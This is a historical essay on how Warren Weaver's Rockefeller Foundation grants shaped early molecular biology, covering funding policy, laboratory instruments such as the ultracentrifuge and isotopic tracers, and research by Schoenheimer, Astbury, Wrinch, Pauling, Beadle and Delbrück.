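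Biochemistry, cell physiology and genetics were better prospects by his rule. They had well-defined problems, good facilities and a supply of recruits, and each had promising areas that the new physical and chemical techniques could open up. In cell physiology he mentioned the work of Robert Chambers, who operated on single living cells under the microscope. In genetics he supported the early work of George Beadle and Boris Ephrussi, and Alfred Kühn's research on eye-colour "hormones". He thought mammalian genetics was also promising in the long run but would need considerable investment in institutions, equipment and people.

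Most of the projects were in biochemistry, but only a few of the people Weaver chose for them, including Vincent du Vigneaud, Hans Clarke and Hans Krebs, were biochemists in the ordinary academic sense. The majority were chemists, physicists, physiologists, mathematicians and biologists, and the older leaders of American biochemistry were absent. Weaver believed that outsiders were doing the most promising work. He also thought that weakness in American organic chemistry was limiting the whole programme, and complained that one could count the field's leaders on less than the fingers of one hand. Kohler credits him with helping to produce, by the late 1930s, a new generation of biochemists who combined the new techniques with a knowledge of organic chemistry and physiology.

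Weaver was more guarded about the results. In a progress report of 16 May 1936, he admitted that a considerable part of the support had "added to the quantity of research in the chosen fields" without significantly changing its nature or quality. He saw the programme's real success in a smaller group of projects and changes of interest that he believed would not have occurred without it, but conceded that even this success was so far more potential than actual. His examples were the work of Pauling, Hogness, Dorothy Wrinch, Robert Robinson, William Astbury and Runnström, and the joint work of Niels Bohr, August Krogh and George von Hevesy.

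More research of the usual kind is still valuable, but another funder might have paid for it, and it is weak evidence that Weaver's method of selection worked. His admission is more persuasive than his list of exceptions, because in the list he was judging his own choices only about three years after he began making them. Pauling's change of subject gives the list some support.

### The separation from Gregg's division, 1937

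While their programmes overlapped, Weaver and Gregg divided borderline projects case by case. These included Einar Lundsgaard's study of the biochemistry of muscle contraction and Henry Dale's research on how nerves transmit signals. The two men worked well together, and in the early 1930s the trustees welcomed this as a sign that the Foundation's divisions did not hinder work on large problems. But the overlap made both programmes vulnerable to complaints about duplication.

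Fosdick succeeded Mason as president in 1936 and encouraged the trustees and officers to discuss such complaints openly. In 1937 he separated the two programmes by subject. Gregg took endocrinology and sex biology, and Weaver was rather relieved to lose them, since they had gone out of fashion. Kohler writes in one place that he gave up nutrition as well, but the Foundation's report for 1938 still lists a nutrition grant in Weaver's division.

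The Foundation had an unofficial policy of keeping its divisions about equal in size, and Weaver argued that a programme narrowed in one area should expand in another. In December 1937, a week after the trustees approved the separation, he pressed Fosdick to admit organic and physical chemistry, which the Foundation had considered too distant from experimental biology. Both had their own headings in the 1938 report. The organic chemistry grants included studies of sex hormones in London and Zurich, which restored part of what he had given up.

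The separation also changed how the Foundation justified Weaver's work, because he no longer had to promise treatments once medical applications were left to Gregg. In the Foundation's report for 1935, Mason wrote that the natural sciences projects would help people understand human development and provide a basis for research in psychiatry. Three years later, the natural sciences chapter described nearly all the year's grants simply as "studies of the phenomena of life".

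### The name "molecular biology"

The Foundation introduced the term "molecular biology" in its report for 1938, and Fosdick gave it a section of his president's review. He explained that biologists had spent the nineteenth century describing life in terms of cells and were now using instruments from physics to study genes and even molecules. "A new biology—molecular biology—has begun as a small but significant salient", he wrote. He attacked the idea of a moratorium on physics and chemistry, since biologists depended on those sciences for their tools. He also warned that a living organism "may well be something more than the sum of its parts". The name appeared a little more tentatively in the natural sciences chapter, which described "a relatively new field, which may be called molecular biology".

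That chapter placed eight grants under the new heading:

| Recipient | Research | Grant | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | Operations on single living cells with fine glass needles | $25,000 | 5 years |
| University of Leeds | X-ray studies of proteins in muscle, nerve and other tissues | $51,000 | 5 years |
| Washington University, St. Louis | Cell physiology and experimental embryology | $50,000 | 5 years |
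| Washington University, St. Louis | Chemical reactions in muscle and other tissues | $17,000 | $5,000 for apparatus, the rest over 3 years |
| Columbia University | Heavy atoms as tracers in metabolism | $71,500 | 5 years |
| Cornell University | Amino acids, proteins and hormones | $31,400 | 3 years |
| University of California | A cyclotron for biological and medical research | $30,000 | As needed |
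| University of Rochester | Radioactive atoms for biological and medical laboratories | $35,000 | 3 years |

Four of these eight grants ran for five years, and five provided at least $10,000 a year, so project grants had become longer and larger since 1934. Together the eight totaled $310,900, or 11 per cent of the $2.83 million that the division appropriated in 1938. More than half of the $2.83 million went to the Chicago endowment.

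The boundaries of the new field were also vague. Fosdick named only four of the eight grants as molecular biology and said others included elements of it. Most of the eight funded the use of physical and chemical techniques to study cells, proteins and metabolism, and none was mainly for the study of heredity. Genetics, which became central to the discipline that took the name molecular biology around 1960, had a separate heading.

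## The techniques the grants moved into biology, 1934–1950

The four most important techniques that Weaver's grants helped biologists to use were the ultracentrifuge, electrophoresis, X-ray diffraction and isotopic tracers. Scientists had some version of each before Weaver made his first grant, so the Foundation's main contribution must have been better machines, more of them, and more people who could use them.

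### The ultracentrifuge

Protein molecules in a standing solution do not settle, because the jostling of the water keeps them mixed. An ultracentrifuge spins the solution fast enough to overcome this. The Rockefeller Foundation (1937) described machines that turned more than 60,000 times a minute and produced a force over 300,000 times as strong as gravity. A camera photographed the solution as it spun. Larger molecules generally move outwards faster, so a mixture separates into layers. The number of moving boundaries shows how many kinds of molecule the mixture contains.

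The Swedish chemist The Svedberg built the first ultracentrifuges at Uppsala in the mid-1920s and worked out how to calculate a molecule's weight from its speed:

M = RTs / [D(1 − vρ)]

Here M is the molecular weight, R the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. s is the molecule's outward speed divided by the centrifugal acceleration, and D measures how quickly the molecules spread by diffusion. The bracket corrects for buoyancy, where v is the volume of a gram of protein and ρ is the density of the liquid. For haemoglobin, s is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ seconds and D about 6.9 × 10⁻¹¹ square metres per second. A gram of haemoglobin occupies about 0.75 cubic centimetres, so the water supports three quarters of its weight. At 20°C the formula gives a molecular weight of about 63,000, close to the modern value of 64,500.

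Svedberg and his colleague Robin Fåhraeus reached a similar figure in 1926, six years before Weaver joined the Foundation, so their discovery owed nothing to its programme in experimental biology. Colloid chemists had expected a protein solution to contain particles of many sizes. The single sharp boundary in Svedberg's photographs showed that all the haemoglobin molecules weighed the same. This result did much to persuade biochemists that a protein was a definite molecule with a structure worth looking for.

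The Foundation's money went into later versions of the ultracentrifuge. Kohler lists a project grant to Svedberg to develop the machine for biochemical work, and reports that the Foundation paid for a number of the first ultracentrifuges built in the United States. Svedberg's design ran on an oil turbine and was so expensive and difficult to maintain that few laboratories copied it. At the University of Virginia, the physicist Jesse Beams and his student Edward Pickels found a way to drive a rotor with compressed air. Pickels then developed this version with Johannes Bauer in the laboratories of the Foundation's own public health division, which was studying yellow fever. According to Kay's *Molecules, Cells, and Life*, Ralph Wyckoff was also designing and building ultracentrifuges at the Rockefeller Institute. In 1937 Weaver's division gave Beams $8,000 towards an electric model, which it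 hoped would be simpler than the oil-driven and air-driven machines.

By then researchers had used ultracentrifuges to concentrate the viruses of yellow fever, a rabbit tumour and several plant diseases. Svedberg's laboratory estimated in 1936 that a particle of tobacco mosaic virus had a molecular weight of about 17 million, some 250 times that of haemoglobin. Later measurements gave about 40 million, but the estimate showed that chemists could measure the mass of a virus.

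Most laboratories had to wait until after the war for an ultracentrifuge. In 1946 Pickels helped found a company that soon began selling a standard electric model. The Foundation had employed him and paid for some of the earlier development, so it deserves part of the credit for the machine's spread, although customers in the late 1940s also had other sources of money.

The ultracentrifuge also led to a persistent error. Svedberg noticed that many proteins seemed to weigh simple multiples of the same amount, and inferred that all proteins contained standard sub-units. The historian Robert Olby writes in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* (1990) that this encouraged the belief that amino acids were arranged in a repeating pattern along the protein chain. Chemists later found that such patterns are the exception.

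### Electrophoresis

Proteins in solution carry an electric charge, which depends on their composition and on the acidity of the solution. In an electric field, they move towards one of the electrodes at a speed equal to the field strength multiplied by a quantity called mobility. Two proteins of the same weight can have different mobilities, so electrophoresis can separate molecules that an ultracentrifuge cannot.

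The separation is slow. In a field of 5 volts per centimetre, under typical conditions, albumin, the most common protein in blood serum, moves about 1.1 centimetres in an hour, and gamma globulin moves about 0.2 centimetres. After an hour the two boundaries would be nearly a centimetre apart if nothing disturbed them. But the current warms the solution, and the warm liquid rises and mixes the layers again.

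Arne Tiselius, a former student of Svedberg's, solved most of this problem in Uppsala. He put the protein solution in a flat-sided, U-shaped cell, which lost heat quickly, and cooled it to about 4°C. Water is densest near that temperature, so small temperature differences hardly change its density and cause little mixing. An optical system showed the boundaries as shadows or peaks. In 1937 he reported that serum contained albumin and three groups of globulins, which he called alpha, beta and gamma.

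Tiselius had written his doctoral thesis on electrophoresis in 1930 and moved on to other subjects. In 1934 a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship took him to Princeton, where he met American protein chemists who needed a better way to separate their materials. He returned to electrophoresis, and the Foundation supported his new apparatus. Of the four instruments, this is the one the Foundation has the best claim to have helped create.

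A second fellowship paid for the American immunologist Elvin Kabat to spend 1937–38 in Uppsala, where he and Tiselius examined serum from rabbits they had immunised against egg albumin. When they added egg albumin to the serum, it combined with the antibodies and carried them out of solution, and the gamma peak shrank. Most of the antibodies had therefore been in the gamma fraction. By the time Kabat went home, he could use both of Uppsala's main instruments.

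The Tiselius apparatus was large and expensive, and few laboratories had one in the 1930s. Electrophoresis became routine only around 1950, when chemists learned to run samples on inexpensive strips of filter paper. The scarcity of the apparatus made training almost as important as equipment. In 1937 the natural sciences division administered 95 fellowships and appropriated $140,000 for its own fellowship programme. It also gave $20,000 for two summers of symposia at Cold Spring Harbor on Long Island, where about thirty specialists spent five weeks discussing quantitative biology. In the previous two summers a few of them had stayed on to do experiments together.

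### Isotopic tracers in Copenhagen

Isotopes are atoms of the same element that differ in mass. They behave almost identically in living tissue, so a biologist can feed an animal an unusual isotope and look for it in the organs. A counter detects radioactive isotopes such as phosphorus-32. Chemists identify stable isotopes, such as nitrogen-15 and deuterium (heavy hydrogen), by their extra mass.

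The Hungarian chemist George von Hevesy first used radioactive tracers in 1913, and a decade later he followed radioactive lead through bean plants. But lead and most other naturally radioactive elements were of little interest to physiologists. Two discoveries removed this limitation. The chemist Harold Urey found deuterium at Columbia University in 1931, and Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie showed in Paris in 1934 that ordinary elements could be made radioactive. Neither discovery came from Weaver's programme, but both were well timed for it.

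Kohler describes an early project grant to Hevesy, Niels Bohr and the physiologist August Krogh to use radioactive isotopes in physiology. In 1935 Hevesy and the physician Ole Chiewitz fed radioactive phosphorus to rats and found some of it in their bones, including those of fully grown animals. The adult bones were not gaining phosphorus overall, so other phosphorus atoms must have been leaving. This was an early sign that the material of the adult skeleton, which doctors had thought more or less permanent, was constantly being replaced.

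For Bohr's fiftieth birthday that year, Danish donors bought him 600 milligrams of radium, which Hevesy could use to make radioactive phosphorus. But this method yielded only small amounts of a few isotopes. The Foundation decided to help laboratories install high-voltage machines that could make many more kinds in larger quantities. In 1937 it gave Copenhagen $12,500 towards a cyclotron and Minnesota $36,000 for a different type of machine and for research with its products. Two laboratories at the Collège de France in Paris received $18,000 between them. Including the grants to California, Rochester and Columbia the following year, the division appropriated $203,000 for tracer research in two years, about 5 per cent of its total for the period.

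These machines were equally useful for nuclear physics, which Weaver's programme did not cover. Aaserud, in *Niels Bohr as fund raiser*, calls Bohr's dealings with the Foundation decisive in his institute's successful move from atomic to nuclear physics during the 1930s. Bohr's Rockefeller grant of the 1920s had been for a physics laboratory, where TIME reported that he planned to study infrared and X-ray spectra. Under Weaver's programme, he could obtain physics equipment by working with biologists.

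The Foundation's cyclotrons had supplied biologists with isotopes for less than a decade when, in 1946, the United States government began distributing them from a much larger source, its nuclear reactor at Oak Ridge. Laboratories no longer had to be near a cyclotron to use isotopes. By then the Foundation had helped show what isotopes were useful for and had trained some of the people who ordered them.

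### Schoenheimer's feeding experiments

The clearest success came at Columbia, where in 1934 the Foundation gave a grant to Urey and a group of biologists and biochemists for biological work with heavy water. Hans Clarke, the head of biochemistry, had just taken in Rudolf Schoenheimer, a German biochemist who had lost his post when the Nazis came to power. David Rittenberg, who had trained with Urey and knew how to handle and measure isotopes, joined Schoenheimer.

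Schoenheimer and Rittenberg studied fat first. Physiologists generally thought an animal burned the fat in its food and kept its stored fat as a reserve for lean times. The two men attached deuterium to the fatty acids in linseed oil and fed small amounts to mice. A few days later they found much of the deuterium in the animals' fat stores, although the mice had not grown fatter. New fat must have been entering the stores while old fat left. Ordinary chemical analysis would have shown no change, because the total amount of fat stayed the same.

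Proteins were a harder and more important case. Most textbooks still followed a 1905 theory by the American biochemist Otto Folin, who distinguished the metabolism of food from the metabolism of the body's own tissues. In his account, the body used a little of the protein in a meal to repair its tissues, broke down the rest, and excreted the nitrogen in the urine. The tissues of a healthy adult therefore stayed largely unchanged, like the metal parts of an engine that burns fuel.

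Once Urey had produced enough nitrogen-15, Schoenheimer could test Folin's theory. This isotope normally makes up only about 0.37 per cent of nitrogen, so even a small addition is detectable. If the theory was right, a full-grown rat that was given a marked amino acid and did not gain weight should soon excrete almost all of the extra nitrogen-15 in its urine.

In 1939 Schoenheimer, Rittenberg and Sarah Ratner reported an experiment with the amino acid leucine. They labelled its amino group with nitrogen-15 and its carbon chain with deuterium, so that they could follow the two parts separately. For three days they added the leucine to the normal diet of adult rats of steady weight and collected everything the rats excreted. They then killed the rats, extracted the proteins from each organ, broke these down into amino acids and measured the isotopes.

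The group's calculation relied on dilution. As an invented example, suppose that the leucine in the food has six extra heavy atoms for every hundred nitrogen atoms, and the protein later taken from an organ has 0.06. Then 1 per cent of the nitrogen in that protein came from the leucine. Since the chemists also knew how much nitrogen the organ contained, they could work out how much of the dose it had taken up.

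After three days, the rats had excreted less than a third of the nitrogen-15, and more than half was in their proteins. The rats had not gained weight, so their proteins must have lost roughly the same amount of older nitrogen. The proteins of the liver, blood plasma, kidneys and intestinal wall took up the most, and those of muscle and skin much less. An earlier experiment with another amino acid, tyrosine, had given a similar result, with about half of the marked nitrogen in the urine and most of the rest in the tissues.

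The second marker, nitrogen-15, showed that the rats were doing more than replacing whole leucine molecules with others. Some of the leucine in their proteins had kept its deuterium but exchanged its nitrogen-15 for ordinary nitrogen. Other amino acids, especially glutamic and aspartic acid, had picked up nitrogen-15, though lysine had picked up almost none. The rats were therefore opening their protein chains, moving nitrogen from one amino acid to another and building new proteins from the mixture.

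Schoenheimer called this "the dynamic state of body constituents", which became the title of his lectures, published in 1942, a year after his death. However, he measured averages over whole organs, so some of the exchange could have come from cells that died or from proteins that the liver released into the blood. This objection became serious in 1955, when David Hogness, Melvin Cohn and Jacques Monod found that a protein in growing bacteria was almost perfectly stable. Later work supported Schoenheimer by showing that animal cells do break down and replace their own proteins, though at very different rates.

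The Foundation deserves a good deal of credit for paying for the collaboration between a chemist who could make isotopes and biochemists who knew which questions they could help answer. Kohler considers the Columbia work particularly successful. But the Foundation had not discovered the isotopes, and Schoenheimer was in New York because of events in Germany. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a New York charity for medical research, also gave the group money, and Urey was keen to find biological uses for his discovery, so the experiments would probably have taken place without Weaver, perhaps some years later or on a smaller scale.

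### X-ray diffraction at Leeds

X-ray diffraction reveals regular spacings between atoms. When X-rays pass through a crystal or a well-ordered fibre, the waves scattered by successive layers of atoms reinforce one another only at certain angles, leaving spots on photographic film. These angles satisfy nλ = 2d sin θ, where λ is the wavelength, d the distance between layers, θ the angle between the beam and the layers, and n a whole number. For X-rays of 0.154 nanometres and layers 0.34 nanometres apart, the first reflection comes at an angle of about 13 degrees. Crystallographers measure the angles from the spots and calculate the spacing.

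Physicists had used X-ray diffraction on simple crystals since 1912, and the Foundation had supported Max von Laue, William Bragg and Linus Pauling before Weaver arrived. The technique was common by 1934, but it was rarely used on the very large molecules of living things, which give blurred pictures with few spots.

William Astbury, who had trained with Bragg, took up this problem at Leeds in 1928 because the wool industry wanted to understand its fibres. He photographed wool and hair before and after stretching them, which could about double their length. Unstretched fibres showed a pattern that repeated about every 0.51 nanometres along their length, while stretched fibres showed amino acids about 0.34 nanometres apart. Astbury concluded that the protein keratin consisted of long folded chains that straightened when pulled. According to Olby, these were the first molecular structures to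 explain a protein's elasticity and strength as well as its chemistry, and Astbury had almost nothing to guide him except German studies of cotton, silk and rubber.

Astbury was right about the folding, but he wrongly imagined flat ribbons. Maurice Huggins and Hugh Taylor in the United States proposed helices, and Pauling's work in 1951 settled the question in favour of a helix.

Weaver especially liked Astbury's work and was funding it by 1936. The five-year grant of 1938 extended the method from textiles to muscle and nerve. Textile money had already paid for the main discoveries about wool, and the Foundation turned an industrial research project into a biological one.

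### Wrinch's cyclol theory

Dorothy Wrinch, a mathematician at Oxford, wanted to solve the structure of proteins by geometry. Most chemists followed Emil Fischer, who had argued early in the century that a protein was a chain of amino acids, but it was hard to see how a loose chain could produce the compact, uniform molecules that Svedberg had found. In the spring of 1936 Wrinch proposed that amino acids joined sideways as well as end to end. Nitrogen in one part of the chain would bond with carbon in another, closing the chain into six-sided rings, and the rings would link into a sheet that she called a cyclol fabric.

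The sheet could fold up into a closed cage, but only with certain numbers of amino acids: 72, then 288, then 648 and so on. At an average weight of about 120 each, 288 amino acids weigh about 34,600, very close to one of the standard units that Svedberg believed in. Max Bergmann and Carl Niemann at the Rockefeller Institute had also used chemical analysis to estimate that egg albumin contained 288 amino acids, so three kinds of evidence seemed to agree.

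Wrinch was the kind of scientist Weaver hoped to bring into biology. She came from mathematics, worked on a central problem and ignored the boundaries between disciplines. Weaver was already supporting her, and he included her in his May 1936 list of successes only about two months after her first short paper on cyclols. The Foundation's 1937 report shows that she also helped to shape another grant. She and Astbury had discussed with the American cytologist Charles Metz how to examine chromosomes with X-rays, and the Foundation gave $5,000 to try it for a year.

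The cyclol theory had serious supporters, including Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. He and Wrinch argued that X-ray photographs of insulin fitted a cyclol cage. In 1939 J. D. Bernal and other crystallographers replied that the data did not support this. Chemists also objected that each new ring bond would leave a hydroxyl group (an oxygen and a hydrogen atom) attached to the sheet, so a cage of 288 amino acids should have had hundreds of them. Chemists did not find these groups in their tests.

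Pauling and Niemann published the most damaging criticism, also in 1939. From the known strengths of chemical bonds, they calculated that a cyclol was less stable than an ordinary chain by about 28 kilocalories per mole for each amino acid. That comes to about 8,000 kilocalories for a cage of 288 amino acids, while a weak hydrogen bond contributes around 5. The cages ought to have opened into chains spontaneously, and no force that Langmuir or Wrinch had suggested was nearly strong enough to hold them together. In the early 1950s Frederick Sanger worked out the order of the amino acids in insulin and found two chains joined by sulphur bonds. The match in numbers had also been a coincidence, because egg albumin has 385 amino acids, not 288.

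Early in 1938, Weaver had asked Pauling for his opinion of Wrinch, and Pauling's reply was hostile. Pauling was right about the chemistry, but he was hardly neutral, since he was one of the Foundation's main grantees in the same field and had his own ideas about proteins. An independent panel might have warned Weaver sooner, or refused to fund a mathematician with no record in chemistry.

Wrinch's failure cost relatively little, because she needed no ultracentrifuge or cyclotron and her theory was definite enough to test within three years. The more serious mistake was to count the theory as a success before anyone had tested it. An error could also pass from one part of the programme to another, as when Svedberg's false rule about weights made Wrinch's cages look plausible.

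### Did the techniques favour proteins over DNA?

Genes consist of DNA, but a reader of the Foundation's reports in the 1930s would have expected them to consist of protein. In 1937 the Foundation described proteins as the main ingredient of living matter and wanted to know what they did "to keep the cells alive and to cause them to reproduce". That year it gave $58,210 to three projects on proteins and enzymes, at Harvard, Stanford and the Carlsberg Laboratory in Copenhagen. The chromosome project with Astbury received $5,000. None of the grants described in the natural sciences chapter was specifically for nucleic acids.

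The instruments may have strengthened this preference, since a biochemist with a new machine would naturally begin with material that gave clear results. Many proteins dissolve easily and form uniform, compact molecules, which are ideal for an ultracentrifuge or a Tiselius cell. The long threads of DNA are fragile, and chemists of the time often broke them while extracting them.

But the preference was older and much more widespread than the programme. Kay traces it through American biochemistry, where Fischer's students led many laboratories, and partly blames it for the eclipse of nucleic acid research in the 1930s. The belief that DNA was too monotonous to carry genetic information was based on the tetranucleotide hypothesis, which held that DNA was a repeating block containing equal amounts of its four bases, the parts that differ from one unit to the next. If each block contains one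 of each base, only six different repeating chains are possible. Olby reports that even biologists who accepted that nucleic acids were necessary for genes to duplicate usually gave them a supporting role, as a frame that held the protein in position.

Some of the Foundation's grantees were also studying DNA. At Leeds, Astbury and Florence Bell took the first X-ray photographs of nucleic acids and found that the units of DNA lay about 0.34 nanometres apart, almost the same spacing as that of amino acids in a stretched protein. Astbury guessed that this match explained how genes copied themselves. He and Bell presented the work in 1938 at a Cold Spring Harbor symposium on proteins, which the Foundation had paid for. The geneticist Jack Schultz, whom Kay names as an early believer in the hereditary role of nucleic acids, worked at Caltech, where the Foundation was supporting genetics.

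The instruments worked for DNA as well as proteins. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, at the Rockefeller Institute, identified DNA as the substance that could transfer a heritable trait from one strain of bacteria to another. They used the ultracentrifuge and electrophoresis to check that their active material behaved like DNA and was not mixed with protein. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase labelled a virus's DNA with radioactive phosphorus and its protein with radioactive sulphur as tracers, and found that mainly the DNA entered the infected bacteria.

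The bias toward proteins therefore seems to have come more from the questions biochemists were asking than from their equipment. The Foundation did not create this bias, but a patron that chose established fields with able leaders was likely to spend most of its money on work based on what those leaders already believed. Weaver's willingness to support outsiders gave some protection by bringing in new methods and people, though most of them still started from proteins.

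Paper chromatography, the technique that finally disproved the tetranucleotide hypothesis, was not one of these four. It is a version of a form of chromatography that Archer Martin and Richard Synge developed in the early 1940s at a wool research laboratory in Leeds, with money from the wool industry. A liquid creeps along a sheet of filter paper and carries different substances different distances, so a chemist can separate and measure the substances in a tiny sample without a large machine. Erwin Chargaff, in Clarke's department at Columbia, read about Avery's result and used the method on DNA. If the hypothesis had been correct, each base would have made up about 25 per cent of every sample. By 1949 Chargaff had shown that the proportions varied widely between species. Adenine, one of the four bases, made up about 30 per cent in human DNA and about 15 per cent in a tuberculosis bacterium.

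## Large grants to a few laboratories, and the withdrawal, 1936–1959

### The return of the large grant

The small project grants of 1934 suited a foundation that was short of money. By the end of 1936 the economy was recovering, and payments on the commitments of the 1920s had passed their peak. The trustees now worried about "scatteration", the risk that many small gifts in many places would achieve little in any of them. In November 1936 Weaver wrote to his assistant director W. E. Tisdale that the lean years were ending, and urged him to look for larger grants to institutions. He gave the example of a proposal for the departments of organic and physical chemistry at Oxford, which the trustees were then considering. Tisdale feared that the trustees' dislike of small projects would lead them to end the grants-in-aid to young scientists. According to Kohler, Weaver saw that his programme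 could only gain, because the trustees would accept bigger project grants.

In 1939 the trustees gave Oxford $115,000 to build and equip a laboratory for organic chemistry. The grant suited Weaver because Robert Robinson, the professor there, worked out the structures of plant pigments and other natural substances, a subject in which Weaver thought American chemists were weak. It also suited the trustees, who could see what they were paying for.

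A much smaller grant to the same university probably did more good. Early in 1940 the Foundation promised the pathologist Howard Florey $5,000 a year for five years, and the money helped his group turn penicillin into a drug. The trustees could not have known this in advance, which is a good argument for continuing small grants alongside large ones. The Foundation also paid for the crystallographer Dorothy Hodgkin's early work on insulin and her work on penicillin, whose structure she solved in 1945. Bodleian Libraries' *The Rockefeller Foundation, 1941-1964*, a catalogue of her papers, shows that the Foundation was still supporting her group in the 1960s.

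The grant for Oxford's new laboratory was one of several in 1939 that resembled Wickliffe Rose's. *1939 rockefeller foundation* (2013), a reposted yearbook article, lists $500,000 to endow the biological departments at Johns Hopkins, $200,000 for biology at Stanford, $189,000 for Yale's primate laboratories and $100,000 for genetics at Missouri, including $80,000 for a building. With the grants to Oxford and Caltech, the total was $1.17 million, at least 59 per cent of it for endowment or construction. Five years earlier, the trustees had barred large projects.

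The change was less complete than that year suggests. *1940 rockefeller foundation* (2013), from the same series, reports that in 1940 the division was still making grants of $12,000 to $40,000 for genetics, cell biology and organic chemistry. Over the whole programme, endowment and buildings took less than 8 per cent of the money. Weaver generally gave large sums to places whose work he already knew from smaller grants. This is a sensible way to limit mistakes, but it favours laboratories that were strong when the funder first found them.

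The trustees reviewed Weaver's programme again in 1938, and this time he guided the committee of experts smoothly. They disliked the name "experimental biology" but approved of almost everything else.

### The grants to Caltech

Caltech is the best place to see what the larger grants achieved. It already had Rockefeller endowment from the 1920s. Linus Pauling became head of chemistry after Arthur Noyes died in 1936, and Thomas Hunt Morgan had built up a strong department of genetics. The main grants in Weaver's time were these:

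| Date | Sum | Purpose and terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | $30,000 | Pauling's work on haemoglobin, over three years from July 1935 |
| 1939 | $70,000 | Part of that year's programme in experimental biology |
| 1940 | $12,000 | Serological genetics, which uses antibodies to detect inherited differences |
| 1942 | $75,000 | Chemistry in its relation to biological problems |
| Under Pauling, year uncertain | $1,000,000 | Endowment that helped to build up organic chemistry |
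| About 1948 | $700,000 | Joint research in chemistry and biology, at $100,000 a year for seven years |
| January 1954 | $1,500,000 | Long-term support for the same research, if Caltech raised an equal sum within three years |

The Rockefeller Foundation's *Confidential Monthly Report* (1949), which the officers sent to the trustees, put the grants to Caltech at $1,240,865. If that total includes the whole seven-year grant, the other grants came to about $541,000. The total cannot also include the $1 million endowment that *Chemical Biology* (1954), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science*, credits to the Foundation. Another Rockefeller board may have provided the endowment.

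Annual support had grown from $10,000 for Pauling's group in 1935 to $100,000 for two departments. Prices had risen by about three quarters, so the real increase was less than sixfold. The 1949 total and the 1954 grant together come to $2.74 million, or roughly 6 per cent of what the Foundation spent on experimental biology between 1932 and 1959. This was a great deal for one institute, but Weaver never concentrated his money in particular laboratories as heavily as Rose had.

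### Pauling and the structure of proteins

Pauling quickly produced results from his first grant for biology. In 1936 he and Charles Coryell weighed blood in a magnetic field and found that haemoglobin is attracted to a magnet only when it has given up its oxygen. The electrons around its iron atoms must therefore rearrange when oxygen binds. The experiment used a physical technique neatly, but it did not show how the protein was built.

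Pauling approached protein structure indirectly. The X-ray photographs of whole proteins were too complicated to interpret, so Robert Corey, who joined him in 1937, began with crystals of single amino acids and short chains of them. He measured the exact distances and angles between neighboring atoms. The calculations for a single substance could take a year by hand, and the work, interrupted by the war, lasted until 1951.

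The measurements showed that the link between two amino acids is shorter than an ordinary single bond between carbon and nitrogen. Atoms cannot rotate freely around this shorter bond, so the six atoms around each link must lie in a plane. Pauling asked how a chain of flat, stiff units could coil so that every unit sat in the same position relative to its neighbours and hydrogen bonds held the turns together. One of the few solutions was a helix with 3.6 amino acids in each turn. Each amino acid extends the helix by 0.15 nanometres, so a full turn is 0.54 nanometres long.

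Pauling hesitated for some time because his helix had a longer repeat than the 0.51 nanometres shown in William Astbury's photographs of wool. He and Corey published the helix in 1951. Max Perutz, at Cambridge, soon found the predicted spacing of 0.15 nanometres in hair and other proteins. Later work explained wool's shorter repeat by showing that its helices twist around one another.

Perutz, Lawrence Bragg and John Kendrew had tried to solve the same problem in 1950 and failed. They allowed the links to bend, and assumed that a helix must have a whole number of amino acids in each turn. Corey's measurements ruled out the first mistake. Each crystal in his series would have been of little use alone, but together they left very few possible structures. This is the clearest example of increasing returns in the programme. A three-year grant could have paid for the first few crystals, but a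 funder looking for results in 1938 would have seen little reason to renew it.

The other major discovery from Pauling's laboratory concerned sickle-cell anaemia, in which red blood cells become rigid and curved when they lose oxygen. Pauling suspected that the haemoglobin was at fault, and in 1949 he, Harvey Itano and two colleagues tested this in a Tiselius electrophoresis apparatus. Haemoglobin from patients moved differently from normal haemoglobin because each molecule carried about three more units of positive charge. People who had inherited the trait from only one parent had both kinds in their blood. A change in one gene had evidently altered one protein. Foundation money had helped to create the instrument and the laboratory, but in their paper the team thanked the United States Public Health Service for the grant that supported the research.

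Pauling made serious mistakes despite generous support. In 1940 he proposed that an antibody takes its shape by folding around a foreign substance, and two years later he announced that he had used this principle to make antibodies in a test tube. Other laboratories could not repeat the experiment, and the theory was wrong. Early in 1953 he published a structure for DNA with three chains and the phosphate groups packed in the centre, where their negative charges would have pushed the molecule apart. He had spent far less time on DNA than on proteins, and had only poor X-ray photographs.

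### Beadle, Delbrück and the study of genes

George Beadle arrived at Caltech on a National Research Council fellowship and worked in Morgan's laboratory in the early 1930s. With Boris Ephrussi, who had a Rockefeller fellowship, he began transplanting the buds that become eyes from one fruit-fly larva to another. Some buds from mutants with abnormal eye colours developed the normal colour in a normal host, which must have supplied a substance the mutant could not make. By transplanting buds between different mutants, they showed that two genes controlled successive steps in making the pigment. Identifying the substances was slow, so Beadle decided to reverse the procedure and start from chemicals biochemists already knew.

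By then he was at Stanford, where he and the biochemist Edward Tatum chose the bread mould *Neurospora*, which can make nearly everything it needs from sugar, salts and one vitamin. They damaged its genes with X-rays, grew each strain on a rich diet, then moved a sample to a minimal diet of just those ingredients. If a strain stopped growing, they added other vitamins and amino acids one at a time until it recovered. The 299th strain recovered with vitamin B6. Crosses with normal mould showed that a single gene was responsible, so the mutant had apparently lost one step in making the vitamin. Beadle and Tatum published this result in 1941, and from many similar mutants they concluded that each gene controls one enzyme.

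Weaver's division supported these experiments, as it had supported the work on flies. The $200,000 for biology at Stanford in 1939 came shortly before the main discovery. Beadle returned to Caltech as head of biology in 1946, after that work.

Max Delbrück also did his best-known work elsewhere. A German physicist, he came to Caltech on a Rockefeller fellowship in 1937 and met Emory Ellis, who was studying viruses that infect bacteria. They showed that an infected cell releases nothing for about half an hour, then bursts and frees several dozen new viruses. This was almost ideal for a physicist interested in heredity, since he could watch something copy itself in half an hour and count the results. When the fellowship ended, the Foundation helped him find a post at Vanderbilt University and paid part of his salary.

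In 1943 Delbrück and Salvador Luria, another former Rockefeller fellow, used these viruses to find out how bacteria become resistant. If contact with the virus caused the change, each cell would have the same small chance of surviving, so the number of survivors would vary little between cultures, with a variance about equal to the average. If resistance arose by chance mutation before the virus was added, the number would vary widely, because an early mutation would leave many resistant descendants and a late one very few. In one experiment with 20 cultures, 11 had no survivors and one had 107. The average was 11.35 and the variance about 700. The bacteria must have mutated before contact with the virus, so they had genes that mutated like those of other organisms, and biologists could use them to study genetics.

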